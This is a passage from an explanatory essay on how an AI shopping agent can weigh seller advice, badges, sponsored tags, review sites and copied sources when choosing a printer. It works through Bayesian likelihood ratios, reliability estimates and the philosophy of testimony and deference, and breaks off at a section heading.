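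A lecturer in an autumn 2025 course from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version that fits ink plans well. Suppose the maker can predict exactly how many pages a household will print each month, while the agent knows only that the number is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The agent wants a plan that matches that number, and the maker wants one that is 10 pages larger. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the plan and its own ideal.

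If the agent believed exact numbers, the maker would report 40 pages for a household that prints 30, and its numbers would soon become uninformative. Rougher advice can still be informative. Suppose the maker calls a household "light" if it prints fewer than 30 pages and "heavy" otherwise. The agent then chooses the middle of the range, 15 pages for a light household and 65 for a heavy one. For a household that prints exactly 30 pages, the maker would like to sell 40, which is 25 away from either plan, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the 15-page plan for households below 30 and the 65-page plan for those above, so it gains nothing by lying.

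In general, a maker that wants to sell *b* extra pages can use two labels that divide at 50 − 2*b* pages. When *b* reaches 25, the dividing line is at zero and no honest advice is possible. When *b* is small enough, the maker can use more than two labels. The most informative advice in each case is as follows.

| Extra pages the maker wants to sell | Ranges it can credibly distinguish | Average gap between plan and need |
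|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact numbers | 0 pages |
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 | 6.6 pages |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 | 14.5 pages |
| 20 | 0–10, 10–100 | 20.5 pages |
| 25 or more | none | 25 pages |

A moderate conflict of interest therefore makes advice less precise but not worthless. An agent should trust advice that a household is a light user more than advice that it needs the 65-page plan rather than the 50-page one. The advice is also more precise at the low end of use, because the maker has little reason to understate how much ink someone needs.

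The model assumes that the agent knows how large the bias is, but real agents have to guess. It also has a less encouraging solution at every level of bias, in which the receiver ignores all advice and the sender, having no reason to be careful, says the same thing to everyone. If shopping agents ignored vendors, vendors would have little reason to tell them anything useful.

### What silence reveals

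Some vendor claims are easier to check than "we recommend", such as a cartridge's page yield, the number of pages it prints under a standard test. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which a seller can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom each began this approach in 1981. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom examines what sort of information sellers withhold and how rational buyers respond.

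Suppose a cartridge prints 100, 200, 300 or 400 pages, each equally likely, and only the maker knows which. If buyers assumed the average of 250 when a listing gave no figure, makers of the 300-page and 400-page cartridges would publish theirs. A missing figure would then mean 100 or 200 pages, which averages 150, so the maker of the 200-page cartridge would publish too. Only the maker of the 100-page cartridge would still leave the figure out, so buyers could infer its yield.

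This reasoning breaks down if the maker may have nothing to publish. Suppose that half of all makers have never tested their cartridges and that buyers can't tell which half. Makers who know that theirs print only 100 or 200 pages can then publish nothing and pass for makers who never tested. A listing with no page count then implies an average of about 217 pages, which is below 250 but well above 100.

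The result also fails if publishing costs more than it brings in, if buyers don't notice that information is missing, or if the maker doesn't know what buyers want. A printer maker that doesn't know whether a customer prefers a fast printer or a quiet one can't tell whether publishing the noise level would help.

An agent can notice what a listing leaves out better than a hurried shopper can, because it can compare what 20 listings include. If 18 of them give a page yield and the one for the maker's own cartridge does not, the agent has reason to suspect that the yield is low. The omission means very little if only two listings give a yield.

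### Commissions

Some advisers make neither product and earn a commission from whichever company gets the sale. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, warn that such conflicts of interest can turn advice into "a curse rather than a blessing", especially for customers who are not wary enough.

Inderst and Ottaviani give commissions a more mixed role in *How (not) to pay for advice* (2012), which models a broker who has to put in effort to learn which financial product suits a customer. A broker who earns the same whatever happens may not bother. A commission that depends on a sale can encourage the broker to find out, provided that customers are wary of the broker's incentives. If customers naively think the advice is impartial, companies raise both prices and commissions, according to an earlier draft (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010). Customers then pay no direct fee for the advice,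 so free advice is a reason to check who is paying for it.

Commissions also make an adviser's recommendations depend on suppliers' costs, as Inderst and Ottaviani show in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). A company with lower costs can afford to pay an adviser more for recommending its product. Some of that saving may reach the customer as a lower price, so the recommendation that pays the adviser most isn't always the wrong one. An agent can check the price to see whether the saving was passed on.

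### The likelihood ratio of a seller's advice

Bayes' rule can quantify the evidence in advice from a seller with mixed motives. Suppose a seller recommends printer A or printer B. With probability *q* it recommends the one that is better for the buyer, and otherwise it recommends the one that earns the seller more. Let *m* be the probability that A earns the seller more, and assume for now that profit is unrelated to which printer is better.

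If A is better, the seller recommends A whenever it is putting the buyer first, and also when it is following profit and A happens to be more profitable. If B is better, only profit can lead it to recommend A. The likelihood ratio of a recommendation for A is therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{recommends A} \mid \text{A better})}{P(\text{recommends A} \mid \text{B better})} = \frac{q + (1-q)m}{(1-q)m}$$

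With *q* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.5 this comes to 1.5, the same as for the invented badge in the earlier example. So advice from a seller that puts the buyer first only one time in five is still some evidence.

If A is certainly the less profitable printer, *m* is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, since nothing but A's quality could explain the advice. No real seller is so well informed. Let *c* be the probability that a seller who tries to pick the better printer succeeds. The ratio then becomes

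$$\frac{qc + (1-q)m}{q(1-c) + (1-q)m}$$

For a seller who is right 90% of the time when it tries, this gives the following values.

| Probability that the seller puts the buyer first | A earns it more | Agent doesn't know which earns it more | A earns it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 9 |

In this model, finding out which product earns the seller more can matter as much as judging how honest the seller is. Advice that costs the seller money is strong evidence even from a seller of poor character, because greed can't explain it. If a shop assistant says the cheaper printer is all a customer needs, the customer should generally listen, unless that printer uses expensive ink, since the shop may then earn more from it overall.

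That exception points to a weakness in the model. Profit is often related to quality, and sometimes it comes directly from the buyer's loss. Suppose the better product is also the more profitable one only 20% of the time, and a perfectly informed seller puts the buyer first one time in ten and otherwise recommends the more profitable product. The seller recommends A in 28% of cases where A is better and in 72% of cases where B is better. The ratio is about 0.39, so its recommendation of A is evidence against A.

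A platform endorsement is a label such as "Overall Pick" that a marketplace gives to a product. A marketplace that sells both printers and takes a similar cut of each has less reason than either maker to favour one. It also loses some money when customers return things or stop coming back. Its label may therefore deserve a ratio from the middle column of the table, perhaps with a fairly high *q*. The agent should lower this if the product is the marketplace's own brand. If the marketplace bases its picks on sales and star ratings, the label mostly repeats evidence the agent already has.

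### The ink subscription and the maker's cartridges

Every visitor sees the ink subscription already ticked, so this default, unlike a shop assistant's recommendation, can't depend on how much this user prints. At best it is evidence that the subscription suits the typical buyer.

Suppose the shop always ticks the box when the subscription suits the typical buyer, and ticks it half the time when it doesn't, to earn more revenue. The ticked box then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the subscription suits the typical buyer from, say, 50% to 67%. But the user prints very little. Suppose the subscription would save money for 10% of such users if it suits the typical buyer, and for 5% if it doesn't. The ticked box then raises the probability that it would save this user money from 7.5% to only about 8.3%.

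The agent can do better by comparing monthly costs. Suppose the subscription costs $2 a month, a cartridge costs $20 and prints 200 pages, and the user prints ten pages a month. A cartridge would last 20 months and cost $1 a month, so the user should not subscribe. But if the ink dries up after eight months, the cartridge costs $2.50 a month, and the subscription is cheaper if it includes free replacements for dried-up cartridges. The decision depends on how fast the ink dries, and the ticked box is not evidence of that.

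The maker's advice to buy its own cartridges is even weaker evidence. A printer maker would very likely recommend them whether or not they were better than other brands, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The maker surely knows which cartridges work best in its printers, but that knowledge has almost no influence on the advice. The lecturer in the MIT course gives a similar example of an employer asking job applicants whether they are good workers, to which every applicant would say yes.

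The reasons a maker gives for recommending its own cartridges can still be useful. "Other cartridges may leak" adds little to the recommendation itself. A statement that the printer's software rejects cartridges without the maker's chip is more useful because it is specific and a customer would quickly find out if it were false. That fact could decide which cartridges to buy, even though it doesn't show that the maker's ink is any better. If the maker said that a rival's cheaper cartridges worked just as well, the agent would have good reason to believe it.

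### What a "Sponsored" tag reveals

A "Sponsored" tag means that a seller paid for the product to appear where it does. Without the tag, an agent might reasonably take a top search result as a sign that the marketplace rates the product highly. But the payment is enough to explain the position, so the position is no longer much evidence of quality, just as a pre-ticked box makes a subscriber's choice weaker evidence of what they want.

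A sponsored product may still be good, and an agent that skips every sponsored listing could miss the best printer. The product's specifications and reviews are as informative as they would be further down the page. If an advertisement costs $4 per sale, a seller who makes $20 on each printer can afford it, but one who makes $3 can't. The $20 might come from cheap parts or expensive ink, or from a good design that costs little to build. A new printer with no sales history may also need advertising to be seen.

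The tag doesn't show how much the seller paid, or whether commercial interests influenced the other listings. A marketplace might rank its own brand highly without anyone paying for the position. The lack of a tag is informative only to the extent that the marketplace labels placements that money has affected.

People may not discount a recommendation even when they know the adviser is paid to make it. Inderst and Ottaviani's 2009 slides on financial advice quote a regulatory reform document on mortgage brokers who are paid by the companies whose products they recommend. According to the document, consumers may still believe that a broker is working for them "even if the conflict of interest is disclosed".

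Requiring sellers to disclose their profit margins can also lead them to reveal less about their products. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, models a seller who releases product information to steer buyers towards the more profitable products. If buyers can see how profitable each product is, steering no longer works, and the seller may stop releasing information. For example, a shop might publish test results for all its printers because they help it sell the high-margin ones. If it also had to show its margins, it might stop publishing the tests, and an agent would understand the shop's motives better but know less about the printers.

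## Estimating how reliable a source is

A source's reliability on a subject is how strongly its statements about that subject depend on the truth. Most of the figures used so far for badges and sellers were invented, and an agent that wants better ones has to estimate them from evidence. This is simplest when the agent already knows how accurate the source is.

Suppose a review site compares four printers and names the one it thinks best for light users. It picks the right one with probability *r*, and when it errs it is equally likely to name any of the other three. If printer A is the best, the site names A with probability *r*. If another printer is the best, the site names A with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The likelihood ratio is the first of these divided by the second, and its logarithm is what the site's choice should add to the log-odds on A:

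$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula as a benchmark for how far language models should move towards a suggested answer.

| How often the site is right | Likelihood ratio | Added to log-odds | A's probability, if 25% before | A's probability, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | −1.10 | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
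| 40% | 2 | 0.69 | 40% | 18% |
| 70% | 7 | 1.95 | 70% | 44% |
| 90% | 27 | 3.30 | 90% | 75% |

At 25% the site does no better than random choice, so an agent should ignore its recommendation. Below 25%, the recommendation is evidence against the printer.

When there aren't four options, the number of wrong options replaces the 3. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses this general version to weigh websites. A site that is right 40% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 when it compares two printers, 2 when it compares four and about 12.7 when it compares twenty. An agent therefore needs to know the number of wrong options before it can turn "right 40% of the time" into a weight.

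### Learning from a track record

An agent that doesn't know *r* can estimate it by counting. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, *a* and *b*, that behave like counts of past successes and failures. Each right answer adds one to *a*, and each wrong answer adds one to *b*. The average estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the agent starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. An unknown site then has an estimated accuracy of 25%, and its choices carry no weight. The agent looks up the site's old recommendations and compares them with lab tests of the same printers.

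| Site's record | Estimated accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Ratio from the raw percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 1 | none |
| 3 right out of 3 | 57% | 4 | infinite |
| 7 right out of 10 | 57% | 4 | 7 |
| 70 right out of 100 | 68% | 6.5 | 7 |

An agent that used the raw percentage would trust a site completely after three lucky guesses. The starting counts prevent this, much as the imaginary reviewers did in the correction for small samples, and their effect shrinks as the site's record grows. An agent with records for many review sites can base the starting counts on how accurate those sites have been.

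The same method works for a badge. If laboratories had tested 100 pairs of printers in which only one had the badge, and the badged printer had won 60 times, those results would support the likelihood ratio of 1.5.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, call this an outcome-based strategy. Their example is a new pregnancy test. The manufacturer tries it on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and so learns how often the test is positive for women who are pregnant and for women who aren't. The strategy needs recurring, observable outcomes. It is hard to apply to shopping, because an agent that buys one of four printers may hear whether its user is happy but won't find out how the other three would have done.

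Rough estimates of reliability may be good enough. Hahn and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs still converge on the truth if its weights are somewhat wrong, as long as it gets the direction of each piece of evidence right and the pieces are independent. With printer cues, independence is usually the harder condition to meet.

### A separate record for each subject

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) point out in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* that a carpenter can give good advice about types of wood but none about neurosurgery. Review sites have specialities too. Suppose the site chose among four printers each time, and was right 70 times out of 100 about print quality but only 3 times out of 10 about running costs. With the same starting counts, its likelihood ratio is about 6.5 for print quality and 1.2 for running costs.

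An agent that pooled the two records would get a single ratio of about 5.6. If its user cared mostly about the cost of ink, the agent would then treat nearly worthless advice as strong evidence, because the site's skill at judging print quality had raised the ratio.

Splitting a source's record by subject leaves fewer cases in each part. A sensible compromise is to start a new subject from the source's record on a closely related one, but count each old case as only a fraction of a new one. The fraction should depend on how well accuracy on one subject has predicted accuracy on the other. A source's accuracy on laser printers is probably a fair guide to its accuracy on inkjets, but a very poor guide to how well it judges whether an ink subscription is worth the money.

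### When the source is a stranger

The agent often has no record to consult. Suppose a blogger it doesn't know writes that printer B still prints well after six months without use. The agent thinks this unlikely, so the post should change its opinion of both the printer and the blogger.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, studied how to confirm a hypothesis with instruments that may be faulty. Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) contains the best-known model of this double revision, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out and test. In the model a source is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. A randomiser asserts the claim with probability *a*. Let *h* be the probability that the claim is true before the report,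 and *t* the probability that the source is reliable. Once the source has asserted the claim,

$$P(\text{claim true}) = \frac{h\,(t + (1-t)a)}{ht + (1-t)a} \qquad P(\text{source reliable}) = \frac{ht}{ht + (1-t)a}$$

The denominator is the total probability of hearing the claim, either from a reliable source because the claim is true or from a randomiser by luck.

Suppose the agent gives the claim a 30% chance of being true (*h* = 0.3) and the blogger a 50% chance of being reliable, and that a randomiser would assert the claim half the time (*a* = 0.5). After reading the post, the agent should give the claim a 56% chance of being true and the blogger only a 37.5% chance of being reliable. The agent's trust in the blogger falls whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, because a randomiser would then make the claim more often than a reliable source would.

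If more bloggers independently report the same thing, the first one recovers.

| Independent bloggers who assert the claim | Probability that it is true | Probability that the first blogger is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 79% | 53% |
| 3 | 92% | 61% |

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen and colleagues studied 100 participants who thought a stock market crash within six months was about 32% likely. When told that an economist was certain it would happen, they came to think a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. When two more economists agreed, they raised their opinion of the first one again. They then learned that all three had gone to the same school, which had a reputation for sloppy teaching, and they lowered both their trust in the economists and their belief in the crash.

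Agreement between independent sources can make an initially unlikely claim more credible than an initially likely one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*, a chapter of the same book. Suppose two independent reviewers, each right 40% of the time, name the same printer. By the formula at the start of this section, the probability that it is the right one rises from 25% to 57% if they chose among four printers, and from 5% to 89% if they chose among twenty. The rise is larger with twenty because two reviewers who are both wrong will seldom pick the same printer out of that many.

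### The danger of trusting whoever agrees

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source's reports are at worst random. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows any level of reliability, from always right to always wrong. In both models, the agent judges a source by how well its reports fit the agent's existing beliefs. Merdes and colleagues doubt that this can work without outside knowledge.

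Suppose an agent has no opinion on whether a cartridge is cheap to run and starts with an average trust of 67% in the seller. The seller calls the cartridge cheap on three pages of its website. If the agent applies Olsson's formulas after each page, its belief that the cartridge is cheap rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 90%, while its trust in the seller rises from 67% to 75%. Both rise even though the seller has only repeated itself. If the cartridge is expensive to run, the agent has treated one false statement as grounds for trusting the next.

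Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that each received ten reports from one source. They varied the source's true accuracy from 0% to 100% and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Some agents used Bovens and Hartmann's model, some used Olsson's, and the rest assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time. When the agents started out undecided about the claim, all three kinds ended up about equally accurate. None coped with sources that were usually wrong. Olsson's agents could in principle recognise a systematic liar, but because they trusted it at first, they believed its lies and took them as further evidence that it was reliable.

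Olsson's agents were better at recognising bad sources when they were told in advance how often such claims are true. This helped most when nearly all such claims were true or nearly all were false. In those cases, though, the agents relied so heavily on this prior knowledge that they practically ignored the reports.

If the agent updates its beliefs after each report and then forgets the details, its conclusions depend on the order in which the reports arrived, which is hard to defend. It can avoid this by keeping every report and recalculating from the beginning. But then its initial trust in the source affects the answer however many reports come in, so it never really learns whom to believe. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither method solves the problem.

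The damage can grow when agents exchange opinions. Hahn and colleagues simulated networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents, all trying to be accurate. Agents that judged sources by their own beliefs were again little more accurate than agents with fixed trust, but they polarised, with some becoming almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. They polarised even when they never communicated, whereas fixed-trust agents that never communicated did not. Communication made the polarisation worse, and more so in larger networks. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that different initial opinions of the sources can be enough to polarise agents.

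An agent should still take implausible statements into account. If a blog gives printer A's weight as 60 kilograms and the specification sheet lists 6, the agent has a good independent reason to trust the blog less. The agent goes wrong when it trusts a source more for agreeing with a hunch, particularly a hunch that came from the same source. It is safer to check a few statements that the agent can verify, such as prices or cartridge types. However, this mainly tests whether the source gets those facts right, and a blog may copy specifications accurately while its assessments of printers are still poor.

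Young and de-Wit (2025) raise a different objection in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, that a single reliability score leaves out bias. They imagine a politician who has repeatedly defended his party's disastrous policies. If he is asked about one of the party's successful policies, he will presumably praise it and be right, but a model that has learned only that he is unreliable predicts another false statement.

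Suppose a website has compared two printers on 20 occasions, named the same brand every time, and been right on 10. Its 50% accuracy suggests that its advice is worthless when it names that brand again, but if it names the other one, the agent should take notice, as it would if a seller recommended the less profitable printer. So an agent should record which way a source errs as well as how often.

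### Scoring sources without an answer key

An agent that reads many sources on many questions can sometimes estimate their accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose three websites each answer yes or no to the same few hundred questions about printers, such as whether a model works with other makers' cartridges. Sites 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, sites 1 and 3 on 66%, and sites 2 and 3 on 62%. If their errors are independent, and each site is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, then site 1's accuracy *p*₁ satisfies

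$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2 \times 0.74 - 1)(2 \times 0.66 - 1)}{2 \times 0.62 - 1} = 0.64$$

This gives 90% for site 1, assuming it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for site 2 and 70% for site 3. The method works because two independent sources have little reason to agree except that both are often right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a more general version of this problem for patient records. They estimated how often each observer made errors even when nobody knew the patient's true answer. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

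1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each source gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to the sources that now look more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Because the second step treats each kind of error separately, the method can detect a source that reports yes too often. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews the many later methods for estimating truth and reliability together from sources that disagree. For an agent, these methods are most useful for plain facts that many websites list. They are less useful for deciding which printer suits a particular user, because the sources may be answering slightly different questions.

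### Copies and shared mistakes

This method depends on the sources making their mistakes independently. Suppose site 3 in the example copies site 2, which is right 80% of the time. Sites 2 and 3 now agree on everything, and each agrees with site 1 on 74% of the questions. The same formula then gives sites 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and site 1, which is actually the most accurate, only 74%. The agent would therefore trust the wrong source, even though the copy added no information.

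Dong and colleagues show how copying can distort a majority vote, using an example of five sources that list where five researchers work. One source is right about all five. Another gets only two right, and two more copy from it. A simple majority vote then gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers.

Shared errors are the best clue to copying, since there is usually one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose two websites are each right 80% of the time and each question has 100 possible wrong answers. Under Dong and colleagues' model, if one site copies 80% of its answers from the other, the two are only 1.2 times as likely as independent sites to share the right answer, but about 400 times as likely to share the same wrong answer. If three shops all list a cartridge as printing 2,040 pages when the box says 240, they probably took the figure from the same place.

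The agent needs to know which answers are wrong before it can use this clue, but it needs to know which sources are copying before it can tell which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both repeatedly, along with each source's accuracy. They tried the method on author listings for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting gave the right authors for 71% of those 100 books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The stores with the most copiers were not especially good. A vote among the ten they list was right for only 58% of the books.

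Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, to judge how pairs of sentences were related. To measure how much their votes were worth, he used a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, and its best member alone did just as well as the panel. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. An agent that asks several models for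 a second opinion should therefore treat their answers as fewer independent opinions than the number of models.

*WISE* (2025) uses Dawid and Skene's method to weigh AI agents in a debate. It gives less weight to agents that answer at random and more to those that consistently side with the majority. This works well if the agents in the majority reached their views independently, but it rewards conformity if they share a blind spot.

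The formula also applies to customers. If the errors of printer A's 2,000 reviewers have a correlation of only 0.01, perhaps because each reviewer had seen the earlier reviews, those reviewers count as about 95 independent ones. With the same correlation, printer B's 12 reviewers count as about 11. Even a slight tendency to follow the crowd therefore removes most of A's apparent advantage in numbers.

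### Combining the printer cues

The user in the earlier example wants a printer for occasional school use. Apart from the cues about ink, the agent has three cues from the shop's page. Suppose it also finds a laboratory that tests the printers itself and prefers B.

The badge keeps its illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of A. Suppose that A's much larger number of reviews, on its own, also has a ratio of 1.5. The star ratings have a ratio of only about 1.1, because there is a 69% chance that A's rating would stay ahead, and De Langhe and colleagues found that more stars went with better test results in only 57% of pairs. The laboratory has been right in 9 of 13 similar comparisons between two printers. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives it an estimated accuracy of 10/15, so its preference for B has a ratio of 2 in favour of B, or 0.5 for A.

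If the agent treats all four cues as independent and starts from even odds, it multiplies 1.5, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.5 together. This gives odds of about 1.24 to 1, or a 55% chance that A is better, so the agent buys A.

But the badge and the number of reviews both come largely from the same buyers. To allow for this, suppose that A outsells B in 62.5% of the cases where A is the better printer and in 37.5% of the cases where it is not. Suppose also that whichever printer sells more has a 90% chance of carrying the badge and, separately, a 90% chance of having more reviews, while the other printer has a 10% chance of each. Either cue alone then has a ratio of 1.5, as before. Both appear together with probability

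$$0.9^2 \times 0.625 + 0.1^2 \times 0.375 = 0.51$$

if A is better, and with probability 0.31 if B is better. Together they are therefore worth 0.51/0.31, or about 1.65, instead of 2.25. Once the agent has seen the badge, the reviews' sheer number adds a factor of only 1.1.

| Cue | Ratio for A, if all are independent | Ratio for A, allowing for shared buyers |
|---|---|---|
| "Most popular" badge | 1.5 | 1.5 |
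| 2,000 reviews against 12 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Star ratings | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Laboratory prefers B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final odds on A | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| Probability that A is better | 55% | 48% |

Correcting the double count changes the choice from A to B. Further signs of popularity, such as a "bestseller" label or a place on a top-sellers list, would hardly help A, because even knowing for certain that A outsells B would be worth only 0.625/0.375, or about 1.67. The laboratory's ranking counts in full because the laboratory bought and tested the printers itself. If it had based its ranking on customer reviews, the agent would have to discount that too.

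## When to defer to another's judgement

In the last calculation, the agent weighed the laboratory's preference for printer B as one of four cues. It could instead have bought whatever the laboratory preferred, without using its own reasoning. Epistemic deference means replacing or adjusting one's own judgement in light of another's because the other is better placed to know. Philosophers disagree about what justifies deference and how complete it should be.

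### Does trust need a reason?

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people tell one another, in speech or in writing. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust testimony only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Without that experience, he writes, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

Some kinds of report have proved more reliable than others, so confidence in them should vary too. Hume advises suspicion when witnesses contradict each other, hesitate, insist too violently, or stand to gain from being believed. He also distrusts news that people enjoy spreading. He gives the example of country towns, where neighbours say two young people of equal standing will marry after they have met only twice, and he says sensible people wait for better evidence.

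The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. He compared testimony with the senses, which people also trust without first proving them reliable. He thought God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when a speaker doesn't deserve trust.

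Hume's modern followers, such as Elizabeth Fricker and Peter Lipton, require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Otherwise, they say, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger. Reid's followers, such as C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, answer that this requirement is too strict. A three-year-old can't have checked her parents' record. A traveller seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to a hotel, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

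Hume's requirement would be especially hard for an AI agent to meet, because nearly everything a language model knows comes from text that people wrote. The agent can add up a bill or run a program, but it can't print a page and look at it. When it checks a review site against laboratory tests, it is still relying on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hybrid view that suits the agent better. The hearer needs only enough reason to keep trust from being irrational, but the speaker must also actually be reliable.

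In terms of the reliability estimates described earlier, Hume and Reid disagree mainly about the starting estimate. An agent following Hume gives an unknown review site no weight until it has a record. One following Reid might start by assuming that the site picks the best of four printers 75% of the time. If the site then gets 70 out of 100 right, and each agent's starting assumption counts for as much as four past cases, their estimates become 68% and 70%. The disagreement matters when there is little or no record, which is common in shopping.

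Whether an agent adopts Reid's default of trusting what others say matters less for the shop's own advice. A follower of Reid would also hesitate over a maker's praise of its own cartridges, because the maker's profit is a reason for doubt. The default matters more for a forum post in which a stranger says that printer B fits on a 35-centimetre shelf. Trust seems right there, since the stranger could easily have measured the printer and has little reason to lie. It would be less safe on a site full of paid or machine-written posts, because people's natural tendency to be honest may have played no part in producing them.

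Reid's default also depends on the hearer noticing when something is wrong. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for this. People depend heavily on communication, but listening to others might stop being worthwhile without some protection against accidental and deliberate misinformation. These mechanisms can assess the speaker's competence and honesty, and whether the claim is believable, but a vigilant person can still believe nearly everything she hears.

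Researchers disagree about how well these mechanisms work. Some philosophers argue against Hume's side by citing evidence from social psychology that people are poor at spotting false testimony. They argue that a hearer who can't tell good testimony from bad will seldom have the positive reasons that Hume's side demands. But the same evidence is also a problem for the view that people should trust by default and watch for warning signs. An AI agent has not inherited human vigilance, so its developers can't assume that trusting by default will be as safe for it as for a person.

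### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If an agent has good reason to think that a source's judgement is better than its own, it still has to decide what to do with its own opinion.

According to the preemption view, an agent that recognises a source with better judgement should set its own opinion aside. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. The literature calls such a source an "epistemic authority", a term that doesn't imply a right to give orders. Zagzebski calls the authority's view a preemptive reason, one that replaces the hearer's other reasons. She gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry, but doesn't weigh that against the law. Arnon Keren argues in *Trust and belief* (2014) that reasons for trusting someone are also preemptive.

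Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the total evidence view, on which an expert's judgement is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with everything else. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, contrasts this with the preemption view, whose believers think authorities differ in kind from other people because they give preemptive reasons where everyone else gives evidence. Leonard raises a new objection to the preemption view.

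The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose the agent picks the better of two printers 60% of the time, a specialist does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 42% of the time, and the specialist will be right in six out of seven disagreements. The agent will be right 90% of the time if it always follows the specialist, but only 75% of the time if it sticks to its own choice in half of the disagreements. Raz concludes that a person can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace their own.

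Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the task is to predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Bias can be another reason to defer. Lackey imagines knowing that she is bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is excellent at it. If she combined the colleague's opinion with her own impressions, her bias would also affect how she combined them. She quotes Paulina Sliwa, who argues that moral advice is useful because it lets people stop deliberating before they talk themselves out of it. An agent that is easily swayed by glossy product descriptions has a similar problem, because they may sway it again whenever it reconsiders a laboratory's verdict.

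Lackey nevertheless rejects the track record argument. She points out that an agent can always follow an expert without ignoring everything else, because the expert's evidence may be strong enough to outweigh the rest every time. In the printer case, for example, the specialist's choice has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the agent's own has a ratio of 1.5, so an agent that weighed them correctly would side with the specialist in every disagreement. The agent that was right only 75% of the time did badly because it used the wrong weights.

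She also argues that some policies are better than always deferring, such as following the expert unless one knows that the expert is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases. In 90 of them it knows nothing that the specialist doesn't, and the specialist is right in 81. In the other ten it knows a decisive fact about its user that the specialist lacks, and the specialist is right in only five. Always deferring gives 86 good purchases, while using its own judgement in just those ten gives 91. Raz explicitly assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", so his argument doesn't cover those ten.

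Preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's opinion, can waste information even when the two parties agree, a problem Christoph Jäger raises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Suppose the specifications make an agent 70% confident that printer B is better, and separate tests make a laboratory 80% confident. If both began with even odds and their evidence is independent, the combined evidence supports about 90% confidence. An agent that replaced its own reasons with the laboratory's opinion would be only 80% confident.

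### A doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour

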